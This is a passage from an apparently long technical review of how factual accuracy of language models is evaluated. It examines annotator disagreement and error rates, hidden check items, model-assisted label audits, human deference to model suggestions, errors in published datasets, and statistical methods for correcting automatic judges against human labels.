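They conclude that about 70% of the disagreements were inherently debatable. For example, the actor Chadwick Boseman isn't known as a producer but did produce one music video, so annotators could disagree about whether he "was a producer". The percentages are consistent with a sample of 19 disagreements, four of them mistakes, so they are very uncertain. But they suggest that better-trained annotators would still disagree.

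Stricter guidelines could remove some of this variation. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions light because they wanted to know how people interpret language naturally. A factuality study has a different aim, and its guidelines can specify whether producing one music video is enough. Annotators would then agree more often, but partly because they were following the same convention.

When annotators disagree, researchers can publish every annotator's labels and score the models separately for each annotator. If the same model comes first each time, the disagreements don't affect the main comparison. If the order changes, the result depends on how people interpreted the text or the guidelines, and a majority vote would hide that.

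## How often annotators are wrong

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy. Suppose two people label claims as true or false, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of the claims. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on 100% of the claims but still be right on only 90%.

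Annotators who work in the same way can easily make the same mistakes. If two FActScore annotators searched only a person's own Wikipedia page, they would both label a fact "not supported" when the evidence was on another page, and the error would not show up in any agreement statistic. Valjakka and colleagues had a second person label 300 of their 900 answers to check reliability, but used the first person's labels as the reference throughout. If both people held the same misconception, an automatic judge that avoided it would be marked wrong.

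### Hidden check items

To measure accuracy, researchers need some items whose right answers they already know. They can hide these among the ordinary items and count how many an annotator gets right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used such hidden items to test specialists on deep research reports, which are long literature surveys that AI systems write after searching the web.

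The annotators were PhD students who had each published as first author in the field they were checking, such as public health or control theory. Each student proposed six research questions, and AI systems wrote reports on them. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and labelled about 40 claims in each, without help from a model. A sentence counted as supported only if the evidence supported every part of it.

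A quarter of the items were check items, with four unsupported ones for every supported one. For the supported items, the researchers chose narrow, cited claims and confirmed that the source backed them up. For the unsupported ones, they altered genuine sentences from the reports. In one sentence, they changed the number of antibiotic-resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In another, they swapped the names of two papers, so each got credit for the other's finding.

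The students knew that their work included hidden test items and that their full pay depended on passing them. They got 60.8% right. About a month after the annotation ended, the researchers showed the students the test items and explained how they had made them. The students accepted 99.3% of the intended answers, so faulty test items are unlikely to explain the low score.

### What the 60.8% measures

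An annotator who marked every check item unsupported without reading it would have scored 80%, or 84% on the released test set, where 120 of the 143 check items are altered claims. The same annotator would be wrong about most ordinary claims, because most of them are supported. The score therefore depends heavily on the mix of items.

The students in Huang and colleagues' study missed roughly 28% to 47% of the altered claims. This range is estimated from the counts because the study doesn't report separate scores for supported and altered items. A score of 60.8% corresponds to 87 right answers out of 143, or 56 mistakes. Only 23 items were supported, so at least 33 of the mistakes were altered claims that the students accepted.

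The students' accuracy on ordinary claims is much less certain. According to the final labels, 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported. If the students accepted all 23 supported check items, they must have caught 53% of the altered ones. With the same rates on ordinary claims, they would judge 87% of them correctly. If they accepted only 12 of the 23, they must have caught 62.5% of the altered ones, and would judge 55% of ordinary claims correctly.

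Both estimates depend on altered claims being as hard to judge as a model's own mistakes, which may not be true. Annotators can easily overlook one changed number in an otherwise accurate sentence. A model's own mistake might be more obvious, or harder to catch if no source discusses the matter. Huang and colleagues based their alterations on errors they had seen in real reports, which makes the test more realistic but doesn't show whether the two are equally hard to judge.

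The result is good evidence that specialists working alone miss many subtle errors in technical text. It doesn't measure how accurately people check facts in general, because comparing a sentence about Donne's career with a known target fact is far easier than finding such errors.

### Auditing disputed labels

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that they call Audit-then-Score, which treats every label as provisional:

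1. An expert labels the claims alone.
2. A model checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits a different one with its evidence and reasoning.
3. The expert audits the dispute and accepts the model's label only if the case for it is stronger.
4. The researchers update the labels and only then score the model against them.

The researchers ran the audit three times, with a stronger checking system each time. Accuracy on the check items rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The later audits also took less work because there were fewer disputes. The students had 621 claims to label at the start and 182 to review in the last round, and the three audits took about a third of their total time.

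The table shows what happened to the check items in the first audit.

| Before the audit | After the audit | Share of check items |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and model both right | Expert still right | 44.8% |
| Expert wrong, model right | Expert corrected the label | 22.4% |
| Expert wrong, model right | Expert still wrong | 5.6% |
| Expert right, model wrong | Expert kept the right label | 13.3% |
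| Expert right, model wrong | Expert switched to the wrong label | 2.8% |
| Expert and model both wrong | Expert still wrong | 11.2% |

The experts weren't simply copying the model. The model was right on about 73% of these items, and the experts were right on 80% after auditing it. But they corrected none of the items that they and the model had both got wrong. An audit of disagreements can't be expected to catch these errors, because the experts and the model agree on them. They will be found only if a later model gets those items right.

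Some of the improvement may also have come from rechecking the same claims, rather than from the model's evidence. The study had no group of experts who rechecked their labels without a model, so its results can't separate the two effects.

Accuracy also depends on how many disputes the experts audit. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the experts had audited only some of the disputes in each round. Final accuracy would have been 89.5% with three-quarters of the disputes audited and 76.2% with a quarter. A project short of money could therefore skip some disputes without losing much accuracy.

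### Model suggestions and the risk of deference

A model can also suggest errors for people to confirm. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) started from 1,586 news summaries that people had already checked against their source articles. They asked GPT-4o to list everything in each summary that the article might not support, and to err on the side of listing too much. They then reviewed the suggestions themselves and discarded the false alarms.

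The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, even though the researchers removed 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had judged consistent with the article, 128 contained errors.

The new count is probably still too low, because GPT-4o also tends to miss one kind of error. In a later test, the researchers examined 150 errors it had missed, and in 102 of them the summary had added something true that wasn't in the article. When people replaced such details with false ones, the model caught 88.1% of the false ones. It seems to overlook additions that match what it learned in training, and reviewers who see only its suggestions won't be prompted to look for them.

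People may also accept a suggestion because it sounds convincing. In the first DeepFact audit, the experts switched from a right label to a wrong one on 2.8% of all check items, or about one in six of those where the expert was initially right and the model wrong. This happened even though the experts knew the subject, had already given their own answer and had been told that the model could be mistaken.

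Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found much stronger deference among 410 online workers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The labels chosen by a majority of workers overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when workers saw no suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they could see GPT-4's labels. Workers who saw the suggestions were no faster but felt more confident. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels it had influenced.

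Choosing a theme is partly a matter of interpretation, but people also defer to models when checking facts, which can be looked up. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 online workers checked claims with either a search engine or a model's explanations. Those with explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but didn't make them significantly more accurate than people using the search engine.

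Deference also makes it harder to interpret a model's score on labels that it helped to produce. The researchers' own checking system, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the finished DeepFact benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. But DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the second and third audits, so some labels may reflect its reasoning. That can't fully explain its lead, because SmolAgents, the challenger in the first audit, scored only 68.8%. Huang and colleagues recommend that experts re-audit the benchmark whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its labels.

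A simple safeguard is to hide the model's answer until the annotator has recorded their own. DeepFact does this, as does *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label speakers' attributes from text. Keeping both the first and final labels lets researchers count how often annotators changed their minds, and in which direction.

### Why annotators miss errors

A text's tone can make annotators miss its errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Online workers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of responses marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

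| Style of the response | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the confident responses, where the researchers found the most. Anyone relying on the workers' labels would have concluded that the confident style was the most accurate.

The researchers' own figures are rough, because they checked only about 50 to 60 responses in each style and knew what they were testing. The difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be chance. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the workers and the researchers on confident text is too large to be due to chance.

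The workers also had little time to search. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error, and the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. FActScore's annotators also had little time, about 15 seconds per fact. Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim in a research report could take hours to check.

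Carelessness is a less likely explanation. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that belonged to a different request, and annotators rated these lower than the genuine response more than 97% of the time. So they were paying attention, but this check doesn't test whether they can spot a wrong date. Annotators also marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong more often, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A poor overall impression apparently influenced their judgement of the facts.

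The evidence on fatigue and missing expertise is more limited. It comes from a pilot for DeepFact in which the researchers labelled reports themselves, and they give no figures. They noticed that annotators became less accurate during long sessions. A specialist in one area of language model research was slower and made more mistakes on a report about a neighbouring area. Second annotators who knew the subject slightly less well than the first often adopted the first annotator's label, which would raise agreement without providing an independent check.

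### Wrong labels in published datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, rechecked 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether one text is consistent with another. Language models labelled the examples first. Two of the researchers then examined every case where the models disagreed with the published label, without seeing either label. The published labels were wrong for 21.2% of the examples in a dialogue dataset, 16.9% in the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues, 8.1% in a fact-checking dataset and 6.2% in a paraphrase dataset.

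Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for labelling errors in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Automatic filters picked out 344 suspicious examples for people to inspect. Of these, 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole collection) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). The remaining 68 were model errors.

Both studies underestimate the number of wrong labels, because nobody rechecked the examples where the models agreed with the published label. The method also tends to inflate the scores of the models used to flag examples, since any correction moves the label towards their answer. GPT-4, one of the models Nahum and colleagues used to find errors, scored 73% before the corrections and 83% after. Seo and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the four models that had flagged examples out of their comparison.

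The corrections also changed the models' rankings. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, a small model called DeBERTa-v3 fell from second place to eighth out of nine. The researchers had trained it on uncorrected labels from the same datasets, so it may have learned to repeat the errors in those labels. In the other study, MiniCheck, a model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth.

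Huang and colleagues found similar problems when they examined cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with older datasets. One of these, SciFact, labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The passage supplied as evidence reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also mentions a rare mutation that appeared to raise the risk. Specialists relabelled 30 disputed claims from another dataset, ExpertQA, without seeing the original label or the model's answer, and agreed with the model on 28. However, they were allowed to use language models, so their judgement may not have been fully independent.

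Annotators sometimes reject claims that are supported and sometimes accept claims that are wrong. The totals that Seo and colleagues publish imply that at least 69 of their 117 corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported, so the original annotators had often missed evidence. The annotation errors that Min and colleagues found in FActScore were also of this kind. In the studies by Hosking and Peisakhovsky, people more often overlooked mistakes in the text. One explanation is that hurried annotators settle on whichever answer requires less searching, which is "not supported" when the task is to find support for a claim and "no error" when the task is to find errors.

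### What label errors do to a score

Suppose a share p of a model's relevant continuations is really true and the rest are false. Annotators wrongly label a share a of the true ones as false, and a share b of the false ones as true. The measured accuracy is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p.

The table applies this to two invented models with true accuracies of 80% and 60%.

| Labelling errors | Better model | Worse model | Gap |
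|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 10% in each direction | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| 20% of false continuations labelled true | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| 20% of true continuations labelled false | 64% | 48% | 16 points |

Errors of 10% in each direction pull both scores towards 50% and shrink the gap by a fifth. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence would take about 1.6 times as many labels. When the errors are all in one direction, the gap shrinks by the same amount, but both scores also rise or fall together. Valjakka and colleagues found that many automatic labellers make such one-sided errors, mostly by flagging correct answers.

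Labelling errors become a bigger problem as models improve. If annotators marked 10% of true statements as false and 10% of false statements as true, a perfect model would score 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 86%, and about two-thirds of its recorded mistakes would be labelling errors. Labels that were good enough to compare GPT-J with OPT-66B could be too unreliable to separate two strong models from 2026.

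Nobody knows the error rate of the FACTOR labels. If, among the continuations labelled true or false, annotators had marked 10% of the true ones false and 10% of the false ones true, the real accuracies would be about 18.5% and 36%, rather than the published 24.8% and 38.8%. The gap would grow from 14 points to 17.5, but its margin of error would grow in the same proportion, so the ranking would be no more certain.

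These calculations assume that annotators err at the same rate on both models, and the results on confident wording are a reason to doubt this. For example, a confident model might be right 60% of the time and a cautious one 70%. If annotators accept every true statement, but also accept 40% of the confident model's false statements and 10% of the cautious model's, the measured scores are 76% and 73%, so the less accurate model scores higher. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias.

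Researchers can correct for such errors if they estimate a and b separately for each model, which requires some check items known to be true and others known to be false. With fifty of each, they could estimate an error rate of 10% with a standard error of about 4 points. FACTOR's true and altered sentences could be used, since their labels are known. But they read like Wikipedia, and an annotator who labels them correctly might still misjudge a loose paraphrase or a confident invention. It would be better to include real continuations from each model as well, once several people have had enough time to settle on the right labels.

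## Checking automatic metrics against human labels

Although human labels contain errors, researchers still use them to find out whether an automatic metric works. They can compare the two in three ways:

- **Agreement on items:** how often the metric gives a continuation or claim the same label as a person.
- **Correlation across texts:** whether the texts that people rate as more factual also get higher scores from the metric. The usual measure, Pearson correlation, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.
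- **Ranking of models:** whether the metric puts models in the same order as the human labels do.

A metric can pass one of these tests and fail another. A metric that scores every model 20 points too low still ranks them perfectly. One that labels every claim true agrees with human labels on 90% of the claims from a model that is right 90% of the time, but it gives every model the same score. FACTOR accuracy passed a ranking test, though only on one pair of models. The automatic labels in MUCH passed a test of agreement with human labels on individual items.

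The right way to check a metric against human labels depends on what the metric is for. A metric used to choose between two models only has to rank them correctly, but one used to highlight doubtful sentences for a reader has to label individual sentences correctly.

### Errors that cancel out

Min and colleagues built an automatic version of FActScore to avoid paying people to check every biography. InstructGPT splits a biography into atomic facts, and a search program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. A language model then uses the passages to label each fact true or false.

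The two judges tested were ChatGPT and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Llama was also combined with a second check, which hides each token of the fact in turn and measures how predictable it is from Wikipedia text. The combined version accepts a fact only if both checks do. For example, Wikipedia describes the architect Samuel Oboh as Canadian. Llama accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the second check rejected it, so the combined version did too.

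The table compares the resulting scores with the human ones. Each column is a system that wrote biographies.

| Who or what labelled the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama with the second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| A coin toss for each fact | 50% | 50% | 50% |

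Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%. This is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, not the share of facts labelled wrongly. The figure uses the best judge for each system, and no single judge stayed below 2% on all three systems. Llama with the second check did so for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but its score for PerplexityAI was 10 points too low. Someone scoring a new model would need human labels to know which judge to trust.

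Min and colleagues suggest running the two better judges and reporting their correlation. The correlation was 0.99 across biographies written by 12 models and by people. That makes the ranking more credible, but two judges can make the same mistakes, and a correlation doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

A small error in an overall score is weak evidence on its own that a metric is accurate. Llama without the second check was only 0.1 points off for PerplexityAI, yet it wrongly ranked ChatGPT first. For ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT judge was 6.8 points off, and a coin toss would have been not much worse, at 8.3 points, because the human score was fairly close to 50%.

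To test agreement on items, Min and colleagues calculated how well each judge identified unsupported facts. On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT judge had an F1 score of 80.2%, compared with 70.5% for Llama with the second check. The published figures are enough to estimate the number of mistakes per 100 facts, if each score is treated as a simple share of facts:

| | Llama with the second check | ChatGPT |
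|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts accepted | 12 | 11 |
| Supported facts rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong labels in total | 24 | 15 |
| Error in the overall score | 0.4 points too high | 6.8 points too high |

The Llama judge made more mistakes than the ChatGPT judge, but its score was closer to the human score because its two kinds of mistake cancelled out. Most of the ChatGPT judge's mistakes were in the same direction.

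These errors won't necessarily cancel out for other models. If a judge rejects a share a of supported facts and accepts a share b of unsupported ones, its errors cancel only when the true score is b / (a + b). For Llama with the second check, a was about 21% and b about 30%, so its errors would cancel at a true score of 59%, close to ChatGPT's human-labelled score of 58.3%. With the same error rates, it would give a model with 90% of its facts supported a score of only 74%.

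The error rates also change with the text. At these rates, InstructGPT's score would have been about 8 points too high, but it was 1.4 points too low. PerplexityAI's score was too low, as the formula predicts, but by 10 points instead of 6. A metric that matched human scores on one generation of models therefore needs checking again on the next.

Both of the better judges ranked the three systems correctly, but a random order would be correct one time in six. They also understated PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT, which was 13 points in the human labels, 7 with the ChatGPT judge and 3 with Llama plus the second check.

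Many of the mistakes came from the search rather than the judge's reading. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that the ChatGPT judge had labelled wrongly. For 70% of them, the five retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact, so a stronger judge given the same passages would have lacked it too. Only one of the 30 mistakes occurred when the judge had the right passage and nothing else to distract it.

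### A correlation that depends on who labels

Lee and colleagues tested their two metrics on free continuations, which makes their study closer to FACTOR. They collected labels for 200 continuations with a range of metric scores. Annotators labelled a continuation 1 if they could find supporting evidence in Wikipedia and 0 if they couldn't, so text that Wikipedia doesn't mention got the same label as text that it contradicts.

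One of the researchers, whom the study calls an expert, spent considerable time labelling each continuation. Two online workers also labelled the continuations. The table shows how the metrics correlated with the expert's labels and with the majority vote of all three.

| Human labels | Share of text entailed by Wikipedia | Share of names missing from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.81 | −0.77 |
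| Majority of the expert and two workers | 0.47 | −0.46 |

The second metric counts errors, so its correlation should be negative. The gap between the rows is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 continuations, the 95% confidence intervals for the entailment metric's correlation are about 0.76 to 0.85 for the expert and 0.35 to 0.57 for the majority.

The majority label differs from the expert's only when both workers disagree with the expert. If the two labels were equally common and these reversals were unrelated to the metric's score, the workers would have outvoted the expert on about 21% of the continuations, or roughly 42 of the 200.

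If both workers had chosen labels by coin toss, the correlation with the majority vote would have been at most about 0.41. The actual correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.47, so the workers' labels apparently added little information about what the metric measures. The workers may have found the task too hard, had too little time, or applied a different standard, such as accepting a continuation that was mostly right. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

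The gap also doesn't prove the expert was right. A researcher who helped design a metric knows what scores well on it and may judge text in a similar way, even without meaning to. The expert's labels and the metric were also both based on Wikipedia, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as an error in both and raise their correlation. Labels from several people with enough time and no connection to the metric would be better evidence.

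Even the correlation of 0.81 might not hold for another set of texts. Correlations tend to be higher when the texts vary widely in quality, and these continuations covered a range of scores. The same metric would probably correlate less well with human labels if the continuations came from a single strong model and were nearly all accurate.

A high correlation with labels of 1 and 0 is also only partly relevant to a study with true, false and neutral labels, because it can't show whether the metric distinguishes a false continuation from one about something else. A metric that treats neutral text as a failure measures something closer to the share of all continuations that are true than to factual accuracy.

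### Who settles the disagreements

When a metric and an annotator disagree, either could be wrong. SAFE is a metric that uses a language model to split a response into facts and check them with Google searches. Wei, Yang and colleagues compared its labels with the human labels for about 16,000 facts from FActScore, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76.

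If those 100 cases are typical, people were wrong on about 21% of all the facts (76% of the 28% in dispute), and SAFE was wrong on up to 7%, plus any facts that both got wrong, which this check couldn't detect. With a sample of 100, SAFE could plausibly have been right in anywhere from 67% to 83% of all the disagreements.

However, FActScore's annotators could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves, also using the whole web. They would therefore have ruled against an annotator who correctly followed the instructions and rejected a true fact missing from Wikipedia.

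This may account for only some of SAFE's advantage, since FActScore's annotators also made ordinary mistakes. The study is good evidence that a model with web search can label facts more accurately than hurried people restricted to Wikipedia, but it doesn't establish that SAFE is better than careful people with the same sources. A fairer test would give both sides the same sources and have someone outside the project settle disputes without knowing which label came from SAFE.

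OpenAI reported a similar result a year later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A model with web access extracted claims from ChatGPT responses and looked for errors in them. People independently judged the extracted claims and agreed with this grader on 75%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, and took this as grounds for trusting the grader. Its account of the check doesn't include the number of claims or who inspected the disagreements.

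A figure of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the people were. Suppose people are right with probability h and the grader with probability g, there are only two labels, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

hg + (1 − h)(1 − g).

If people are right 80% of the time, 75% agreement implies that the grader is right 92% of the time. If people are right 90% of the time, the same agreement implies that the grader is right only 81% of the time. The formula is unchanged if the two accuracies are swapped, so agreement alone can't show whether people or the grader are more accurate. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depends entirely on the inspection of the disagreements, which it describes in the least detail.

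Raw agreement tends to be high when most claims are correct, so Cohen's kappa or a full table of both sets of labels would have been more informative. Because people judged only the claims the grader had extracted, the check couldn't find errors in claims the grader had missed.

The headline comparison could still be right. OpenAI reported that the share of claims with errors was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, o3. A grader that makes mistakes at the same rates on both models will usually understate such a reduction. For example, suppose the true error rates are 10% and 5%, and the grader catches 80% of errors but also flags 5% of correct claims. The measured rates are then 12.5% and 8.75%, a reduction of 30% instead of 50%. But the grader could overstate the reduction if the newer model's mistakes were harder to spot.

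### What newer system cards check

OpenAI has since changed the test. The version in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The earlier GPT-5.6 card uses the same two measures. Neither card's hallucination section describes a human check of the labels.

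The users' flags are also a kind of human label, but they apply to the old responses and aren't always right. If a user flags a correct statement, the new model does better on the resulting test by avoiding that statement.

Counting repeated errors is similar to FACTOR's fixed-fact approach, because the claim is known before the new model writes anything. It also has FACTOR's problem with neutral text. A model can avoid repeating an error by stating the correct fact or by not mentioning the subject, and the count doesn't distinguish the two. The share of responses with any error doesn't distinguish them either, since a response that leaves the subject out may contain no errors. Reporting true, false and neutral labels for each flagged claim would show which of the two happened.

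The selection of conversations can also favour a new model. If some of the flagged responses came from the older model in the comparison, the test includes cases chosen because that model failed on them. Even the same model would probably do better on those cases if it tried again, because some of its original errors were due to chance. OpenAI warns that these error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

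The GPT-5.6 card also mentions a judge for fabricated facts, which OpenAI used to predict how the new model would behave in ChatGPT. OpenAI had the model continue real conversations and labelled the results. It did not consider the predicted increases in unwanted behaviour particularly risky, partly because fabricated facts were very rare and this judge was known to have lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms.

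An automatic judge's false alarms are a good reason to distrust the rate it measures, but a weaker reason to dismiss an increase in that rate. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 responses contain a fabricated fact, and the judge flags all of these and 0.1% of the others. Only a third of its roughly 150 flags are right. If the number of responses with fabrications doubles to 100, the flags rise to about 200, an increase of only a third. So a constant rate of false alarms would hide part of a real increase. But a new model's style could also trigger more false alarms and produce a spurious increase. To check for this, people would have to read a sample of the flagged responses from both the old and new models.

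### Facts labelled by doctors

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) reports its human check in much more detail. In this study, AI systems answered medical questions already addressed by Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many studies and are widely used in medicine. A pipeline of models split each answer into atomic facts, and a judge labelled each fact as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review.

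To test the judge, two doctors independently labelled 129 facts, and a third settled their disagreements. They took about six minutes per fact. The doctors didn't know whether a fact came from a model or from the review. In a second task, they labelled whether a model's answer included each of 119 facts from the reviews.

| | Is the fact supported by the review? | Does the answer include the fact? |
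|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two doctors | 69.1% (kappa 0.52) | 83.2% (kappa 0.66) |
| Average agreement between a doctor and the judge | 69.5% (kappa 0.51) | 85.4% (kappa 0.70) |
| Judge's accuracy against the final labels | 83.0% | 90.3% |

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. The first two doctors agreed on about 89 of the 129 facts. If those labels became final and the third doctor always sided with one of the two on the rest, the first two doctors matched the final labels on an average of 84.5% of the facts. The judge matched the final labels on 83.0%, so on this task it was about as accurate as one doctor working alone.

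That probably overstates the judge's performance slightly. Jung and colleagues tried three models with different prompts, temperatures (which control randomness) and amounts of reasoning, then reported the best combination's result on the same facts they had used to choose it. With so few facts, some of its lead over the other combinations is likely luck. Testing it on new labelled facts would give a fairer estimate.

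The doctors also had more evidence than the judge, whereas in SAFE's case the automatic system had the wider source. The doctors read the full review, while the judge saw only the abstract and the plain-language summary because many of the full reviews are behind a paywall. The judge couldn't find details that appear only in the body of a review, so the comparison may understate what it could do with the full text.

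Some of the judge's mistakes came from reading too literally. One fact to be checked was that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute rhinosinusitis. The review found no benefit for the common cold or for a closely related nasal infection, in children or adults. Both doctors accepted this as support, but the judge rejected it because the terms didn't match. Jung and colleagues point out that systems that paraphrase medical terms more freely could lose more points from such mistakes.

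The judge's accuracy is least certain on contradictions, because only 19 of the 129 labelled facts contradicted the review. Yet one of the study's main findings is that 45% to 84% of answers, depending on the system, contained at least one contradicted fact. Even a low rate of false alarms can raise this figure substantially. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of facts as contradicted, an answer with 20 facts and no contradictions has an 18% chance of being flagged, and at 3% the chance is 46%. These rates amount to about one and three mistakes among the 110 labelled facts that didn't contradict the review, so the human check is too small to distinguish them.

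Small differences between systems are also uncertain. Without access to the reviews, OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored an F1 of 0.337 and o4-mini-deep-research scored 0.315. Jung and colleagues found this gap statistically significant, but their test accounts for variation between questions and not for the possibility that the judge treats the two systems' wording differently. Newer models have scored higher, up to 0.411 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

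### Correcting a judge with its error rates

Researchers can use human labels to correct an automatic judge's overall score, as well as to check whether the judge is good enough. The judge labels everything, people label a small part of it, and researchers use the differences to adjust the score.

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity, s, is the share of true continuations that the judge labels true. Specificity, c, is the share of false ones that it labels false. As in the formula for annotators' errors, if a share p of the continuations is really true, the judge will label

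m = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

of them true. Solving for p gives

p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 continuations that address their target facts, and a judge labels 65% of them true. People label a random sample of 200:

| | Judge: true | Judge: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
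| People: true | 122 | 34 | 156 |
| People: false | 2 | 42 | 44 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The judge recognised 122 of the 156 true continuations, so s is 78.2%, and 42 of the 44 false ones, so c is 95.5%. The corrected accuracy is

(0.650 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.782 + 0.955 − 1) = 82%.

The judge was too strict, and its 65% was about 17 points too low.

The formula divides by s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller this value is, the more the correction magnifies any error in the estimates of s and c. On ChatGPT's biographies, it was about 0.66 for FActScore's ChatGPT judge and 0.50 for Llama with the second check. Llama's uncorrected score was closer to the human score, but correcting the ChatGPT judge's score to the same precision would have taken fewer human labels. A judge's accuracy on individual items therefore matters even to researchers who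 only want an overall score.

With this method, the labelled items don't have to be a random sample. Researchers can choose equal numbers of true and false continuations, which helps when one kind is rare. But the judge has to make mistakes at the same rates on those items as on the rest.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct approach. It starts with the judge's average over all the items and adds the average difference between the human and automatic labels in the checked sample:

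estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on checked items.

True counts as 1 and false as 0. In the example, people labelled 78% of the sample true and the judge labelled 62% true, so the average difference is 16 points. Adding this to 65% gives an estimate of 81%.

The same formula can be written as the human figure plus a correction from the judge. People labelled 78% of their sample true. The judge scored that sample at 62%, compared with 65% for all 10,000 continuations. The sample therefore seems to have contained slightly more errors than the full set, so the method raises the human figure by 3 points.

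A refined version multiplies that adjustment by a weight, which is usually between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. With a weight of 0, the judge's labels have no effect on the estimate. The best weight for these data is about 0.54, which gives 78% + 0.54 × 3% ≈ 80%.

The table compares the methods on the same invented data.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Standard error |
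|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (10,000 labels) | 65% | 0.5 points |
| People alone (200 labels) | 78% | 2.9 points |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 82% | 3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 81% | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a weight | 80% | 2.3 points |

The judge alone gives the worst estimate. Its standard error is by far the smallest, but a standard error reflects only random variation. Correcting the judge's estimate with its sensitivity and specificity is less precise here than using the 200 human labels alone, because the correction uses those labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, not to estimate the model's accuracy directly. This makes it a poor choice when people have labelled a random sample, but it remains useful when the labelled items come from elsewhere.

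The weighted version is as precise as about 330 human labels alone. This is a useful reduction in human labelling, but much smaller than one might expect from 10,000 automatic labels. The reduction depends on how often the judge and the people agree, which was 82% of the time in this example. If they agreed only 75% of the time, as in OpenAI's check, and the model was right 80% of the time, the unweighted version would be less precise than the human labels alone.

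Prediction-powered inference doesn't require a good judge. If people label a random sample, the unweighted estimate is correct on average however many mistakes the judge makes. If the sample is biased, for example because annotators skip long or difficult continuations, the estimate can be wrong on average. If researchers deliberately sample some groups more heavily, as Muhlgay and colleagues did, they have to weight the differences between the human and judge labels by the size of each group.

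When some continuations are neutral, researchers can estimate the share of true labels and the share of false labels separately, then divide the true share by the sum of both to get factual accuracy. They shouldn't just remove the continuations the judge labels neutral, because it may have mislabelled some true or false ones.

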